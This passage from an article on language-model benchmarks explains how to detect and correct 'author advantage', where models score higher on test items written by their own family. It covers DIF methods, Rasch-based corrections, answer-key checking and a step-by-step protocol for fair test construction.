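A tester can also use DIF analysis to drop the items that favour a model family, give those items a separate difficulty for each family, or estimate the family's gain on its own items and subtract it.

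#### Dropping items

Dropping flagged items is the crudest method. It works only if the analysis can find the right items, which is unlikely with 120 models, and if most of the test is neutral. Halpin's robust average is gentler but has the same weakness when one author wrote most of the test.

Dropping items can also shorten a test considerably. For an average language, deleting every item with significant DIF would remove nearly half of the translated mathematics problems that Dhar and colleagues studied. The choice of items can also reverse many close rankings without making it clear which order is right, as the low-DIF rescoring in the previous section showed.

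#### Separate difficulties for each family

Instead of dropping an item that favours one family, the analyst can let its difficulty differ between that family and the rest. The item still helps to compare models within each family and the other families with one another, but it no longer helps to compare the favoured family with the rest.

International school tests do this with countries. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Measurement Bias*, analysed the 2022 results of PISA, a test of 15-year-olds, for 277,138 students in 37 countries. Their equation is

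logit P(pass) = discrimination × ability + easiness + shift(item, country)

Many combinations of abilities and shifts fit the data equally well. Ouyang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute shifts. This choice is correct if enough of the true shifts are zero.

Pooled authorship suits this assumption well. If each author favours only its own family, and at least three families write equal shares of the test, then most families have no shift on any given item, and each family has no shift on most items. The method can then find the true abilities. The method fails if one family wrote more than half the test, because it counts that family's advantage as ability. It also fails with only two families, because an item that helps one looks the same as an item that hurts the other.

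Rankings can depend on which correction the analyst uses. In reading, the new method ranked Finland 22nd, while a version of PISA's method ranked it 14th. Portugal ranked seven places higher by the new method than by the PISA version. Simulations favour the new method, but nobody knows the true order of the real countries. PISA lowered its threshold for giving a question a separate difficulty in a particular country from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that its reports don't clearly explain the choice.

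The problem is harder with language models because there are so few of them. A test with 1,000 items and five families would need up to 5,000 shifts, and 60 models would give only 60,000 results to estimate them from.

#### Subtracting the family's gain

The crossed design needs far fewer estimates because it uses one gain for each pairing of family and author. Five families and five authors give 25 gains, five of which are for families on their own items. The analyst fits abilities, item easiness and gains together, then reports the abilities without the gains.

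If a family has only one model in the test, fitting the gain gives nearly the same ability estimate as leaving out the family's own items. The gain can take whatever value fits the model's results on those items, so the ability estimate depends on the other items. The main benefit of fitting the gain is that the tester can publish it. When a family has several models, its own items also help to compare them with one another, which they couldn't do if they were left out.

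A tester who has too few language models to fit a Rasch model can do the subtraction item by item. *TraceDance* (2026) calculates an offset for each response, which is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the share of the other eight models that passed the item. Suppose a model's offsets average +10 points on its family's items and +3 on everyone else's. The 7-point gap is an estimate of its author advantage that allows for most of the difference in difficulty between the two sets of items. If the other models include its relatives, the estimate will be too low.

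*TraceDance* uses the offsets to check whether its tests put the next Doubao at a disadvantage. The tests might be unusually hard for it because they come from records of real use in which a model misbehaved, and most of those models were earlier versions of Doubao.

*MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, shows why the subtraction matters. Models from the families that helped build it scored 5.88 points higher than the rest, but their lead was no larger on the tasks that models had written than on the other tasks. They were probably just better models, so subtracting the whole 5.88 points would have understated their ability. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of task also test different skills.

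The method also works for grading. *K-Bench* (2026) does a similar subtraction with judges' marks, using the other judges as the standard. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself an extra 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place. The free software package *aiDIF* compares an item's DIF under AI grading with its DIF under human grading. If the two are equal, the AI has only reproduced the human graders' pattern. The package puts the two sets of difficulties on one scale by assuming that most items are unaffected.

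### When the flagged items measure a real skill

The main objection to correcting for DIF is that it can remove something the test was supposed to measure. Suppose a biology test is 20% genetics, as its specification requires. Family A is 0.6 logits better than its rivals at genetics and equal to them on everything else, so its overall lead should be about 0.12 logits. A DIF analysis flags the genetics items. If the tester deletes them, A's lead disappears and the test no longer covers genetics.

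*The trade-off between model fit, invariance, and validity* (2020) considers this problem in PISA science items. It argues that it can be valid to keep an item, delete it or give it a separate difficulty for each group, depending on whether the cause of the DIF is relevant to the skill being tested. The analyst therefore has to look at the item's content before choosing.

Maeda and Lu note that content reviews of human tests often give confusing or inconclusive results, and the two language models that labelled Zheng and Yang's items did no better. Reviewers who know which family an item helps may also find a reason to keep or delete it, so it is better to hide that information from them.

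Results on items by other authors can settle many cases that reading the items can't. If A also leads by 0.6 logits on genetics items written by people and by unrelated models, the lead reflects skill and should stay. If A leads only on the genetics items it wrote itself, the cause is more likely to be its answer keys, its wording or its choice of topics within genetics. This comparison needs genetics items from every author, which is another reason to set quotas for each subject before anyone writes an item.

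### Checking the answer key

Pooling spreads the benefit of wrong answer keys among the models that wrote the test, but it doesn't correct the keys. In *Silencer*, about 11% of keys were still wrong after the models that wrote the questions had compared answers. A model that answers those questions correctly loses marks, whichever model wrote them. An independent check of the keys removes the errors, so it should come before any statistical correction.

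People can check a test's answer key without solving every question. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, had 21 models answer 380 multiple-choice questions. Experts then reviewed 20 questions that almost no model got right and 20 that every model got right. They removed two of the 40 and revised 19, and *BioEVAL* left all 21 out of its scoring. The error rate in the other 340 is probably lower, because the researchers picked the 40 reviewed questions for their extreme results.

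The items that most suggest author advantage are those that the author's family passes and most other models fail. The tester should apply the same rule to every family when choosing items to review, or the review will correct only the errors that help one family. The tester should also review a random sample to catch errors that all the models share.

Code can check answers more thoroughly when they are computable. *A-RSI* (2026) is a system that generates practice tasks for models that read images. Its researchers used programs to recompute the answers to 1,000 tasks independently, and all of them matched the key, so the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. However, the programs worked from a text record of each task, so they couldn't detect an image that didn't match its record.

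Scoring with a program doesn't prevent an author's advantage if the answer key came from a model's own work. *DynamicMCPBench* scores entirely with software, but it takes its standard from a recorded run in which a model completed the task. Another model fails if it takes a route that isn't in the recording. Human annotators checked one strong model's results and disagreed with half of the failures (230 of 461). A model that tends to repeat its own family's route would lose fewer marks this way, which might explain part of GLM-5.1's high score on its family's tasks.

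A tester can also limit how much the author invents. For *SOMA* (2026), a test about first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only filled in fixed question templates, and rules derived the right and wrong options from existing annotations of the videos. The builders also removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without seeing the video. *SOMA* describes this as a second protection against favouring Gemini, but it is adversarial filtering, which could put Gemini at a disadvantage. There is no reason to expect that disadvantage to cancel out any advantage Gemini gets from writing the questions.

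For mathematics, a proof checker can replace the answer key. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so an author model gets no credit for repeating its own mistake. But someone has to translate the question into the checker's formal language. If the author model mistranslates it, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a person should compare the translation with the original question.

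Even a good key doesn't guarantee a neutral test. In the test by Tang and colleagues, the key is the instruction specifying which flaw the author should plant in a conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote the published version and ranked second of 21 models on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other models hardly moved. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the Opus version had only 107 pairs of conversations, against 652 in the published one. Still, each model ranked higher on the version it wrote, as author advantage predicts, and both are recent models. A tester who has checked every key should therefore still divide the writing among several models.

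### A protocol for testers

Suppose a tester wants to compare a dozen models from seven developers. The following plan would cost much less than a fully human-written test:

1. **Fix the specification.** Set the subjects, the share of items for each, the format and the language before any model writes an item. Decide at the same time how to score the test, so that nobody can choose the method that gives the preferred winner.
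2. **Choose the authors.** Have five unrelated model families write 200 items each from the same prompt, and have people write another 400 that have never been online. Ask the human writers whether they used a language model. Two of the seven developers are then outsiders.
3. **Check the keys.** Use code or a proof checker where possible. Elsewhere, have models from other families solve each item without seeing the key, and have a person settle every disagreement. A person should also solve 100 random items on which all the models agree with the key. If none of those 100 is wrong, the error rate among such items is probably below 3%.
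4. **Keep tested models out of the filtering and grading.** If that is impossible, follow *CoEval* (2026), which never lets a judge grade a model from its own vendor, and have people grade a sample of the answers without knowing who wrote them.
5. **Run every model on every item.** Keep the full response matrix, including each family's results on its own items. The tester needs those to estimate the gain, even though they won't count towards the main score.
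6. **Score without own-family items.** Fit a Rasch model to the remaining results, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. Each author family still has 1,200 items, enough to measure its lead over an outsider to within about 4 percentage points.
7. **Estimate the gains.** With one model per family, the margin of error on a family's gain from its own 200 items is roughly 0.3 logits, so a true gain of 0.3 could easily go undetected. The average gain over the five families has a margin of about 0.14, which is enough to show whether authorship matters on this test.
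8. **Compare three rankings.** Score the models on all the items, on items by other families, and on the human-written items alone. If two models swap places between these rankings and the differences are within the margins of error, report a tie.

The published report should name the exact version of each author model and include the prompt, the number of items from each author, and which items were removed and why. It should also give the error rate found in the keys, all three rankings, and the estimated gains with their margins. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, already covers how many items developers used, how they chose any subset and who made the answer key. The name of the author model could be added to this list. A developer who publishes several such tests should compare family gaps only for families that appear in all of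 them, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, because adding a family to one test changes the average.

A tester who can't afford five authors can use one from a family outside the comparison and have the answer keys checked independently. This avoids most of the problem at almost no extra cost, provided that none of the tested models was trained on that author's answers.
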